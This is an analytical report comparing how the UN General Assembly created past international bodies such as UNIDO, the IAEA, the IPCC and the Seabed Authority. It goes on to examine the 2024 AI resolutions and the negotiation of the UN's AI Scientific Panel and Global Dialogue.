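The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) began as a body inside the UN and later became a specialised agency. The Assembly created it on 17 November 1966, by resolution 2152 (XXI), to promote industry in developing countries. It was autonomous but depended on the Assembly for its administrative budget. According to a UNIDO timeline, the Assembly endorsed a plan for the conversion in 1975.

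The conversion took ten years. In December 1977 the Assembly adopted resolution 32/167, on the conference that was to write the new constitution, by 125 votes to 1 with 10 abstentions (voting record, UN General Assembly, *United Nations Conference on the Establishment of the United Nations Industrial Development*, 1977). The conference adopted a constitution at its second session, in Vienna, on 8 April 1979. Before the constitution could take effect, 80 states had to ratify it, consult one another and notify the Secretary-General that they were ready. It took effect on 21 June 1985.

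The United Nations treaty record shows some of the governments' disagreements over UNIDO. The first article of its constitution commits the organization to helping establish a "new international economic order", a slogan of developing countries in the 1970s. When the United States ratified the constitution, it declared that the phrase had no fixed meaning. The Soviet bloc objected to paying for technical assistance out of compulsory dues, and the Soviet Union announced that it would put the relevant part of its contribution into an account at its own Foreign Trade Bank. Soviet-bloc governments also insisted on having one of the Deputy Director-General posts.

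When UNIDO gained its own budget, its members also gained the right to leave. Article 6 of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Constitution of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization* (2026) lets a government withdraw simply by depositing a notice, which takes effect at the end of the following fiscal year. Twelve governments left between 1988 and 2017, including Canada, the United States, Britain, France and Australia, which left twice. While UNIDO was part of the UN, these governments could not have stopped paying for its administration without falling behind on their UN dues.

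Britain left UNIDO in 2012 because of concerns about its focus, results and value for money, but kept funding UNIDO projects, and its programme commitments now total £125 million. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Constitution of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization*, Britain confirmed in June 2026 that it would rejoin, partly because it had no vote on how the organisation runs. It had not yet acceded in September 2026, and it has negotiated terms under which its dues will need no new government spending until at least April 2030.

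UNIDO has 171 members under the treaty, so the conversion did not ruin it. But the second founding came nearly 19 years after the first, and the conversion exposed UNIDO to a loss of income that UNEP has never faced in its core budget, even though UNEP depends on donors.

### Scientific committees and the climate talks

In the mid-1950s India called for an immediate end to all nuclear explosions. The United States wanted to go on testing, so as a diversion it proposed a study of the effects of radiation on health. The Assembly agreed unanimously, and in resolution 913 (X) of December 1955 it founded the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, its first scientific committee on a new technology. The committee first met the following March.

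The committee did not stop the tests, but Fischer writes that it became the official international authority on the effects of radiation from all sources, military and civilian. It still reports to the Assembly. A scientific body may prove useful even if a government supported it to put off a decision.

UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization, a specialised agency, founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. The panel held its first session that November, and the Assembly endorsed its creation on 6 December in resolution 43/53, adopted without a vote. The panel did not need that endorsement to exist. UNEP's authority to help found it did come from the Assembly, though, because the 1972 resolution that created UNEP also told its council to promote scientists' contribution to assessing the environment.

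In resolution 43/53, the Assembly also asked for early work on a possible climate convention. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990. On 21 December of that year, the Assembly adopted resolution 45/212, again without a vote, which set up a committee to negotiate the convention in time for the UN conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The committee adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change on 9 May 1992, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994. The convention created a yearly conference of its members and a permanent secretariat.

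The United States opposed binding limits on emissions, and the negotiators met the deadline partly by leaving such limits out. Governments have been negotiating over them ever since.

The IPCC cannot bind anyone, and several proposals for AI copy it for that reason. It became influential because its findings informed a treaty process, which began within months of its first report.

### Declarations that came before treaties

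On 13 December 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 1962 (XVIII), a declaration of legal principles for outer space. Under these principles, no state could claim the Moon or any other part of space, and each state would be responsible for what its nationals did there. The United States and the Soviet Union, the only countries then able to launch people into orbit, said they would respect the principles. Three years later governments agreed on a treaty that included most of the principles. The Assembly commended the treaty in resolution 2222 (XXI), and it entered into force on 10 October 1967.

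The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds its members but created no organisation. Each government authorises and supervises its own space companies. States discuss the subject in a committee of the General Assembly that became permanent in 1959, before the 1963 declaration and the treaty. A declaration can therefore lead to binding rules within four years without creating an institution, if the most influential states prefer to supervise their own activities.

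The effort to regulate seabed mining took six times as long but did produce an institution. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, urged the Assembly to prevent a scramble for the minerals of the deep ocean floor by the countries able to mine them. On 17 December 1970 the Assembly adopted resolution 2749 (XXV) by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The resolution declared the seabed beyond national waters to be the "common heritage of mankind" and called for a treaty to found an international body that would manage it. The same day, the Assembly decided to convene a conference on the law of the sea.

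The conference opened in 1973 and adopted a convention in 1982, by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the declaration in 1970, voted against the convention, mainly because of the mining powers it gave to a new International Seabed Authority, which could require companies to share their technology. Most other industrial countries stayed out too. By late 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed, nearly all from developing countries, and might enter into force without the countries able to pay for the Authority or mine the seabed.

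In July 1994 governments agreed to drop the compulsory transfer of technology from the seabed mining terms and to give industrial countries more power to block decisions. The International Seabed Authority came into existence in Kingston, Jamaica, on 16 November 1994, almost 24 years after the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on the seabed. The United States has not joined.

The declaration's central idea and the plan for an institution survived all this, but how much power the institution would have over companies from rich countries changed. The Assembly had been able to postpone that question in 1970 because a declaration does not have to answer it.

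### A treaty that began with a divided vote

The UN's convention on cybercrime began with a divided vote, whereas the first votes in all the cases above were unanimous or lopsided. Russia proposed a committee to draft the convention, and on 27 December 2019 the Assembly agreed, in resolution 74/247, by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions. Well under half of the UN's members voted in favor. The United States and the European Union's members voted against because they already had a cybercrime treaty, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, and feared that a rival treaty would help governments censor the internet.

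The opponents then took part, since the committee would draft the treaty whether or not they attended. In May 2021 the Assembly gave the committee a deadline and allowed it to decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority if it failed to reach consensus. The committee did not finish at its planned final session but agreed on a text in August 2024. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024, in resolution 79/243.

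Human rights groups still objected to the treaty's provisions on sharing electronic evidence, and 40 states have to ratify it before it takes effect. It sets up a conference of its members rather than a new agency, and the UN's existing office on drugs and crime will supply the staff. The case shows that a narrow majority can start a negotiation that its opponents later allow to finish, though not yet that such a treaty will work.

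Other negotiating committees have had mixed results. The United Nations survey of Article 22 lists one that the Assembly set up in December 2001 to write a convention on the rights of people with disabilities, which the Assembly adopted five years later. In 2004, another committee, created in December 2000, completed a convention on the immunity of states from foreign courts, but by 2024 too few governments had ratified it for it to enter into force.

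A third committee, set up in 1996, produced a convention against nuclear terrorism, which the Assembly adopted in 2005. The Assembly also told the committee to write a comprehensive convention on terrorism, and renewed that instruction in 2000, 2002, 2006, 2008 and 2009. Largely the same delegates worked on both, but by 2024 there was still no comprehensive convention because governments could not agree on whom to exempt from the definition of a terrorist.

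### The cases compared

The table gives the time from the resolution to a working institution or, where there was none, to a treaty.

| Case | Resolution | Vote (yes–no–abstain) | Instrument | Result and time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | 1 (I), January 1946 | Unanimous | Resolution | Commission first met in June 1946; stopped work in 1949 with no agreement |
| IAEA | 810 (IX), December 1954 | Unanimous | Treaty, 1956 | Agency in July 1957; 2 years 8 months |
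| Radiation committee | 913 (X), December 1955 | Unanimous | Resolution | First meeting in March 1956; 3 months |
| Outer space | 1962 (XVIII), December 1963 | Unanimous | Treaty, 1967 | Binding rules but no agency; 3 years 10 months |
| UNIDO | 2152 (XXI), November 1966; 32/167, December 1977 | 125–1–10 on the second | Resolution, then treaty of 1979 | Specialised agency in June 1985; 18 years 7 months from the first resolution |
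| Seabed Authority | 2749 (XXV), December 1970 | 108–0–14 | Treaty, 1982, revised 1994 | Authority in November 1994; 23 years 11 months |
| UNEP | 2997 (XXVII), December 1972 | 116–0–10 | Resolution | Council and director elected the same day |
| IPCC | 43/53, December 1988 | Without a vote | Decisions of two UN bodies | Panel already at work |
| Climate convention | 45/212, December 1990 | Without a vote | Treaty, 1992 | Secretariat and yearly conference under a treaty in force from March 1994; 3 years 3 months |
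| Cybercrime convention | 74/247, December 2019 | 79–60–33 | Treaty, 2024 | Text adopted after 5 years; needs 40 ratifications |

Ten famous cases, picked by hand from thousands of resolutions, cannot establish a rule. Most are famous because something came of them. Resolutions that called for an institution but led to no action are much harder to find, so the table makes success look more common than it is. The possible causes of success also overlap. For example, governments are more willing to set a deadline when they already expect to agree, so a deadline may reflect likely success as much as cause it.

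Even so, the size of the first vote was a poor guide to what followed. The Assembly was unanimous about the Atomic Energy Commission, which achieved nothing, while its badly split vote on cybercrime led to a treaty. The support of the great powers mattered more, especially when an institution needed something only they could supply. The IAEA needed their uranium and reactors. The Seabed Authority needed the countries with mining companies, and most of them joined only after it changed its terms. UNEP needed little from any one government, so it could start work even though ten countries had abstained.

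The bodies that fared best financially had a modest guaranteed income and raised the rest from voluntary contributions. UNEP has always worked this way. The IAEA eventually adopted a similar arrangement, in which compulsory dues pay for its staff and inspections and voluntary contributions pay for most of its technical aid. UNIDO's compulsory dues looked more secure, but the governments that disliked paying them left the organization.

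Most of the treaties needed a mandate to negotiate, but a mandate did not guarantee a treaty, as the cases of the atomic commission and the terrorism committee show. A fixed date seems to have helped the climate and cybercrime talks. By contrast, the Assembly told the atomic commission only to proceed "with the utmost despatch", and the law of the sea conference lasted nine years. The IAEA's founders finished quickly without a deadline from the Assembly, but they were under pressure from the American threat to go ahead without Moscow.

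These plans differed most clearly in how much they required governments to give up at the outset. Baruch asked governments to hand over their atomic industries, while the IAEA's Statute required an annual payment. Governments adopted the climate convention without limits on emissions, and the Seabed Authority opened only after they had reduced its powers. Founders who asked for less got their institutions sooner but left the harder commitments for later. A second treaty supplied much of what nuclear inspection lacked, after China had become the fifth country to test a bomb and the existing nuclear powers had their own reasons to stop a sixth.

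## The AI resolutions of 2024 and what they commit states to

The UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265, 21 March 2024), consists mostly of advice to governments about their own AI policies and about helping poorer countries use the technology. It does not ask governments to create a new institution. The Assembly had made such requests in other fields. In 1954 it named the atomic agency that it hoped governments would found, and in 1970 it called for a treaty to create a seabed authority.

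The United States proposed the text and negotiated it for nearly four months. FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution* reports that 120 countries sent comments and thousands of edits, according to a senior American official who spoke to reporters. The talks took more than 40 hours and included "lots of heated conversations" with Russia and China, according to an official quoted in Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution to Safely Develop AI* (2024).

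More than 120 countries co-sponsored the resolution. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), lists China among them but not Russia. Neither Russia nor any other country asked for a vote.

### The meaning of "safe, secure and trustworthy"

The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" came from an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. An official quoted by FedScoop said the administration had tried to turn the order's definitions into something other governments could accept. In the preamble, the Assembly describes such systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, privacy preserving, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible. A system must have these qualities throughout its life cycle, from "pre-design" to decommissioning.

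The definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI lists nine qualities but gives no test for any of them. Only "reliable" comes close to what an engineer would expect "safe" to mean, that a system does not cause accidents, or "secure", that it resists attack. The Assembly set no threshold and appointed nobody to judge, so a government can call its own systems safe, secure and trustworthy without breaking any rule.

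Much of the AI resolution concerns using AI to reach the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which the Assembly adopted in 2015 on matters such as poverty, health and education, with 2030 as the target date. Governments had already agreed several sets of AI principles in smaller groups or through UN agencies. A note in the American Journal of International Law, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), found the new text distinctive for linking AI so thoroughly with development and for the breadth of its support. The development goals probably helped to win that support, since most UN members import AI and worry about being left behind.

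### The thirteen operative paragraphs

Several paragraphs contain more than one verb, so the table sorts the resolution's contents by the people or bodies who are supposed to act.

| Addressee | Verb | Paragraphs | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The members collectively | Resolves | 1, 2 | Close the AI gap between and within countries; promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI for development |
| States | Calls upon | 4, 5 | Help developing countries to gain access to AI; stop using systems that cannot respect human rights |
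| States | Urges | 7 | Share good practice on managing data, and cooperate on it |
| States | Encourages | 3, 6, 9 | Develop national rules; take 17 kinds of measure on safety, bias, privacy and other matters; promote competition |
| Companies and other non-state groups | Invites, encourages or calls upon | 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 | Join in much of the above; obey the law and respect human rights |
| UN agencies and programmes | Calls upon | 10 | Continue to assess and improve their work on AI |
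| The international community, or nobody in particular | Acknowledges, encourages, recalls, looks forward | 8, 11, 12, 13 | Keep discussing and studying AI governance; await two UN processes; note the UN's role |

"Resolves" sounds like a decision, but paragraphs 1 and 2 contain no sum of money, deadline or responsible body. They are statements of intent.

Most of the advice to states leaves them room not to follow it. Paragraph 6 applies "where appropriate" and in line with each country's "national priorities and circumstances". Some of the advice is also indirect, as when the Assembly encourages governments to promote good AI by "encouraging" effective measures for testing it. The strongest verb the Assembly addresses to states, by the ranking in the UN's drafting guide, is "urges", which it used for sharing good practice on data. It used the weaker "calls upon" for the much more important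 demand about human rights.

The resolution also limits its support for technology transfer, which developing countries have long wanted from richer ones, to transfer "on mutually agreed terms". Before the Assembly adopted the resolution, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told it that her government took those words to mean "a voluntary basis", according to the General Assembly record.

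Only paragraph 10 is directed at the UN system itself. In it, the Assembly asked agencies to "continue" their existing work "within their respective mandates and resources", so it gave them no new tasks or money. Specialised agencies such as UNESCO also have their own governing bodies, which are free to ignore the Assembly's advice.

No operative paragraph of resolution 78/265 uses the verbs "decides", "establishes" or "requests". The Assembly did not ask the Secretary-General for a report or put the subject on a future agenda, which it routinely does in other resolutions. Under the earlier distinction between recommendations and internal decisions, 78/265 is almost entirely a recommendation.

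### The demand to stop using some systems

The resolution comes closest to a prohibition in paragraph 5, where the UN General Assembly called on all states to stop or refrain from using any AI system that is "impossible to operate" without breaking international human rights law, or whose use creates "undue risks" to people's enjoyment of their rights.

The paragraph adds no new duty concerning systems that cannot comply with the law. A state that has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for instance, must already respect privacy and free expression, so it may not run a system that inevitably violates them. The words about undue risk go further, because a system can be risky without having violated anyone's rights yet. Human rights law sometimes obliges governments to guard against foreseeable harm, but it has no general rule that they must switch off every system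 whose risks are "undue", and the Assembly did not explain how much risk is undue.

If a police force scans crowds with face recognition software, its government could argue that warrants and audits make the practice lawful, while critics might say that no safeguard can make mass scanning compatible with privacy. Paragraph 5 leaves the government to decide whether its own use is lawful. The demand also applies only to using a system. A company that builds one and sells it abroad falls under the same paragraph's more general statement that human rights must be respected throughout an AI system's life cycle.

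Three months earlier, in December 2023, the UN General Assembly had made nearly the same demand in resolution 78/213, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023). That version told states to stop using such systems "unless and until" adequate safeguards were in place. The 2024 resolution is little different in practice, although it looks stricter without that clause. If safeguards can make a system lawful, it was never "impossible" to operate lawfully, and if they reduce a risk enough, the risk is no longer undue.

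Even so, nine civil society organisations "strongly" commended paragraph 5 in a joint statement, ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, and said it had been hard to get such language accepted. They wanted governments to go further and ban particular technologies, including software that claims to recognise emotions or detect gender. The Assembly did not name any technologies, which is probably one reason nobody objected.

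### Existing duties and new advice

Other parts of the resolution also repeat what the law already requires. The Assembly reaffirmed that people have the same rights online as offline, a formula it had used before. In paragraph 9 it "encourages" companies to obey applicable laws, which they must do anyway, and to follow the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 standard that remains voluntary.

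Most of the new material is in the 17 items of paragraph 6. Governments should promote:

- testing for risks before AI systems go into use
- ways for users and outsiders to report flaws, misuse and incidents
- watermarks or labels that help people recognise AI-generated content
- human oversight of automated decisions, with redress for people they harm
- training data in more languages
- research on how AI affects jobs, and help for workers who lose out.

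No general rule of international law required any of this in March 2024, although some national and regional laws were beginning to. ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories called the list a "useful menu of options", which seems about right, since a government can adopt as many or as few of them as it likes.

Viviana Munoz Tellez of the South Centre, a think tank that belongs to developing countries, was less satisfied. In *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she described the recommendations on regulation as limited and criticized the Assembly for setting goals without proposing a way to reach them. She also objected that the text does not distinguish narrow AI tools from very capable systems that might escape human control. The resolution mentions "advanced" systems in passing in an item on sharing information, but otherwise gives the same advice for all systems,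 from spam filters to frontier models.

Her complaint about the lack of a plan is hard to answer. Paragraph 4 lists seven items on helping developing countries, including computing resources, research funding and technical assistance, but does not specify an amount, a date or a government that will pay for any of them.

### The limit to non-military AI

The preamble restricts the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" to systems "in the non-military domain". The American official told FedScoop that leaving out military uses was a "purposeful choice" meant to help reach consensus, and that governments were discussing them elsewhere. The United States had drafted a declaration on the responsible military use of AI by itself, and 54 countries had endorsed it by the time the journal note appeared.

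ARTICLE 19 and the other groups objected that safety standards matter at least as much for armies as for civilians. They also argued that nobody has defined the boundary for systems with both military and civilian uses. For example, a traffic ministry and an air force could both use a model that identifies vehicles in satellite images. The groups also warned against blanket exemptions for national security. The resolution is better than they feared on that point, because its preamble excludes only the military domain, and police or border agencies are not normally military.

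The exclusion of military systems may not apply to paragraph 5. It is part of the definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, and paragraph 5 concerns "artificial intelligence systems" without those adjectives. A lawyer could argue that the paragraph therefore covers military systems too. The sponsor clearly did not intend this, and *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* treats the whole resolution as non-military. Armies remain bound by the laws of war regardless of what the resolution excludes.

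The UN later took up military AI separately. On 6 November 2025, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved two resolutions on it by large majorities. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported that the United States and Russia opposed them. If the 2024 text had covered weapons, it would probably have needed a vote as well.

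### Whether the resolution authorised new bodies

Four paragraphs could be read as a mandate for new institutions. The Assembly acknowledged the importance of "continuing the discussion" on AI governance and encouraged more research on the effects of AI (paragraph 8). It also acknowledged that the UN "uniquely contributes" to global consensus on the subject (paragraph 13). It looked forward to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy then under negotiation, and to a review, due in 2025, of progress since the World Summit on the Information Society (paragraphs 11 and 12).

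None of these provisions creates an institution. The research in paragraph 8 resembles the work of the later scientific Panel, but the Assembly addressed it to "the international community" and did not assign it to anyone. The UN had already scheduled the Compact and the review, and neither depended on an AI resolution. Praising the UN's ability to build consensus doesn't give any of its organs a new power.

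The journal note *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* also concludes that the text sets goals and principles but "does not create rules", start the drafting of a binding instrument, or propose any form of international AI governance. Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that the United States, the resolution's sponsor, had designed it "to amplify the work of existing United Nations entities", and she named the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Human Rights Council. She also hoped the resolution would complement future UN initiatives, which left room for new bodies but did not request any.

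Governments that wanted binding rules on AI used a treaty. In May 2024, two months after the Assembly adopted its first AI resolution, the Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI. It requires the states that join to take measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

### The Chinese-led resolution of July 2024

On 1 July 2024 the Assembly adopted a second AI resolution, 78/311, again without a vote. China led it, and the United States supported it. Lederer (2024), in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, reported that it had more than 140 sponsors and that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary.

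The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is narrower. Its 15 operative paragraphs concern capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use AI themselves. The Assembly encouraged richer states to offer training, share knowledge and set up joint laboratories, and developing countries to include AI in their national plans. All cooperation is voluntary, and technology transfer is again "on mutually agreed terms".

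The resolution's one internal decision is in paragraph 15, where the Assembly requested a report from the Secretary-General, within existing resources, on the difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity.

China's text borrows heavily from the American one, but its definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" omits "privacy preserving" and "responsible" and moves development to a separate phrase. It also leaves out the American paragraph 5's demand to stop using unlawful systems, although states "must" still respect human rights. In March the Assembly had recognised a need for more collaboration to promote a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and in July it called on the international community to provide one. That call suited China, whose companies faced American export controls on advanced AI chips, but it gave China no legal claim against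 those controls. The July text also excludes military uses more plainly, stating that the whole resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes".

No paragraph of the resolution calls for international frameworks and agreements on AI governance, although the South Centre's director, Correa (2024), wrote in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* that it does, and that these include common ethical standards. The nearest is paragraph 13, in which the Assembly asked the UN system to improve cooperation on capacity-building through "voluntary and transparent cooperation frameworks or initiatives". These might include a training programme or a shared fund, which are much more limited than an agreement on how to govern AI.

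### Effects without binding force

Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning norms that bind nobody but may still influence conduct and later law. American officials had high hopes for this resolution. Sullivan said the world now had "a baseline set of principles" for AI (*Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Vice President Kamala Harris called the adoption a historic step towards clear international norms. Thomas-Greenfield, the most careful of the three, said that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice" but told reporters it was "just the first step", according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

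The best evidence of influence is the vocabulary. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" passed from an American executive order into a resolution that China co-sponsored, and then into a resolution that China wrote. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the phrase remains in both resolutions. Common terms save negotiators time because they can copy language that every government has already allowed to pass. However, governments adopt a phrase most readily when it commits them to little, and this one lost part of its definition in just over three months.

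The AI resolutions' influence on later UN decisions is harder to show. The Assembly reaffirmed 78/265 in the July text and listed it in the opening of the resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue. In resolution 80/173, the outcome of the 2025 review anticipated in paragraph 12, the Assembly expressed concern about "digital divides between and within countries", much as it had in both AI resolutions. But resolution 78/213, which predates both, uses almost the same words, and UN texts repeat one another so much that a shared phrase proves little about where an idea came from.

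The more important effect may have been political. In the earlier cases, the support of the great powers mattered more than the size of the first vote, and in 2024 the United States and China each backed the other's resolution. Neither text bound them, so this support was easy to give, but it showed that both would accept the Assembly as a place to negotiate about AI, at least on civilian uses. If either had refused, a proposal for new UN bodies would have been unlikely to succeed.

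The remaining possibility is that the resolutions help to create customary law. The circumstances of their adoption favour this, judging by the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Nobody objected to 78/265, and most UN members sponsored it. The demand in its paragraph 5 had already appeared in resolution 78/213, which the General Assembly also adopted without a vote.

The content of the resolutions is much weaker evidence that governments believed they had a legal duty to test AI systems or label their output. Governments that believed this would not normally "encourage" one another to do it "where appropriate". In the preamble to 78/265, they also described AI governance as "an evolving area" in need of further discussion, which is close to an admission that the rules did not yet exist.

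There is also very little on record about what governments thought they were agreeing to. Only the United States spoke on the text before its adoption. Mexico, which had not sponsored it, tried to explain its position afterwards, but the Assembly's president had moved on to the next agenda item and refused. The Assembly's record includes Mexico's protest at being denied the floor but not its views on AI.

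Such explanations matter because a government can support a resolution and still reject part of it. India voted for the successor to 78/213 in a recorded vote in 2025, but its delegate, Mangalanandan (2025), registered a reservation about the text's condemnation of internet shutdowns in *Explanation of Position on the resolution "Promotion and protection of human rights"*. The reservation did not concern AI.

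Paragraph 5 is the most likely to become customary international law because it has the firmest wording and the longest history. Human rights treaties already bind most states to its clearest part, so a customary rule would matter mainly for states outside those treaties and on the question of undue risk. Even there, the resolution could only help to show that states believe they are legally bound. The state practice would have to come from governments switching off risky AI systems and saying that the law required it.

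## How the Assembly created two AI bodies, September 2024 to August 2025

Neither of the 2024 AI resolutions called for a new institution. The plan for the Panel and the Dialogue originated with a group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023, before governments began negotiating the first of those resolutions.

### The Secretary-General's advisory body

Guterres had suggested an advisory body on AI in 2020, in a plan for digital cooperation, and he did not need a vote to set one up. The Charter makes the Secretary-General the UN's chief administrative officer, and secretaries-general have often asked outsiders for advice. The terms of reference for the body he created, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, are printed in its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) and cite no Charter article or Assembly resolution. Guterres chose the members after a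 public call and nominations from governments, convened them for one year, and could extend their term himself. Donors paid for the small staff, so the Assembly did not have to approve a budget. According to the UN, the body had 39 members from 33 countries, serving in a personal capacity.

This was a quick way to start, but it gave the group no standing of its own. The group could advise and publish, but only the Assembly could create a permanent body with a claim on the UN budget and a duty to report to governments.

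The group published its final report on 19 September 2024. It objected mainly that most governments had no part in existing efforts to govern AI. It examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 and the OECD, both made up mostly of rich countries. The seven members of the G7 had joined all of the initiatives, and 118 countries had joined none. The report made seven recommendations to address this, starting with a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue.

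### Why the group did not propose an agency

The terms of reference for the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had invited detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI, but the body decided against one for the time being. It wrote that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

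In its report, the group doubted the popular comparison with the IAEA. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, and governments control much of the supply, whereas the most powerful AI capabilities are spread across companies and states. Nuclear weapons, which the IAEA was set up to prevent, are expensive to build and difficult to hide, but the group expected AI weapons to be inexpensive and easy to hide.

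The group named three developments that could change its answer: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the release of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and any sign of "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. It conceded that waiting for such a threat to appear might leave any response too late, so it proposed that the scientific panel keep watch and that governments could use the dialogue to report serious AI incidents voluntarily.

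That is a sensible compromise if the two bodies receive those jobs. Resolution 79/325 does not mention incidents and does not ask the Panel to watch for any of the three developments. The Panel can still choose to study them as risks.

The political judgement fitted the law, since such an agency would normally have needed a treaty, while a panel and a meeting did not.

### What the Compact took over

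On 22 September 2024, three days after the report came out, the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact (the Compact) as an annex to resolution 79/1, the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on the UN's future. The negotiators cannot have relied much on the finished report, but they had seen the interim report of December 2023, and the group's members had briefed governments several times since then.

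| Recommendation of the advisory body | What the Compact did with it |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel, with a yearly report, quarterly digests and urgent reports on new risks | Committed governments to establish a panel |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | Committed them to start a dialogue, without saying how often it would meet |
| Exchange for AI standards | No new body; a call for standards organisations to work together |
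| Network of training centres with computing power and data | No new body; encouragement for training partnerships |
| Global fund for AI | A request for a report on voluntary ways to pay for AI skills and equipment |
| Framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Plans for an office covering digital technology as a whole |

Governments kept the two proposals that involved study and discussion. They left the fund, which would have cost the most, for further study. The Compact did not settle the Panel's size, who would choose its members or what the Dialogue would produce. It asked the Assembly's president to appoint two ambassadors to work out these points with governments.

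On the day the Assembly adopted the Pact, Russia and a few allies proposed an amendment to it stating that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, which Article 2(7) of the Charter already provides. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. That motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote. The amendment would not have removed the two AI bodies. Russia's wider complaint was that the negotiators had ignored its objections, and the size of the vote suggests that few governments were willing to reopen the text for Russia's sake.

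### The drafts of 2025

The president chose the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. The timeline in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists twelve sessions with governments between January and June 2025, and two with companies, civil society and other outside groups. The ambassadors published a paper of ideas, a first ("zero") draft, and five numbered revisions. The table covers the texts up to Rev 4 and the adopted text.

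| Text | Who would choose the Panel | Governments' link to the Panel | What the Dialogue would lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper of ideas, 28 February | A selection committee, after open nominations | Not specified | Non-binding outputs |
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | The elected advisers | A summary by the co-chairs |
| Rev 1, 15 May | A committee of 20, half chosen by states and half by the Secretary-General | A "Plenary on AI", meeting twice a year | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
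| Rev 2, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes a closed list of 40; the Assembly appoints | One discussion a year in the Assembly | A chapter in the Compact's review |
| Rev 3, 24 June | As in Rev 2, but without the word "closed" | Up to two discussions a year | A separate Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Rev 4, 17 July | As in Rev 3, but without special attention to states' nominees | Up to two discussions a year | A negotiated declaration |
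| Adopted text, 26 August | As in Rev 4, with attention to states' nominees restored | Up to two discussions a year | "Common understandings" |

The hardest dispute was over how close governments should be to the scientists. Under the zero draft, reproduced in a response by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), the Panel would have twenty experts to run the work and forty advisers, eight from each of the UN's regional groups, to contribute to it. In ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), civil society groups called this structure unclear and asked for safeguards against "corporate capture" and domination by states.

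Rev 1 replaced the two committees with a single Panel of 40 members and added a Plenary on AI for governments. *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks, describes the Plenary as a subsidiary of the Assembly that would discuss the Panel's work and give the Panel input. The IPCC has a similar plenary of governments, which sets the rules and approves the summaries of reports.

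Oweke, who represented the G77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the Panel, for guidance on its administration, and a larger part in nominating experts. Oweke writes that richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Rev 2 dropped the plenary, and the bloc said it could not support that draft, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) by Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation. The organisation also disliked Rev 2, but because it thought the new way of choosing experts gave states too much control.

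In the end, developing countries gained due consideration for their nominees and a second yearly discussion in the Assembly. Richer countries got a Panel whose report no government has to approve. Governments can therefore disown the findings more easily than if they had gone through them line by line. But according to Oweke, the IPCC's assessments take six to seven years, and a report on AI that took that long would be badly out of date.

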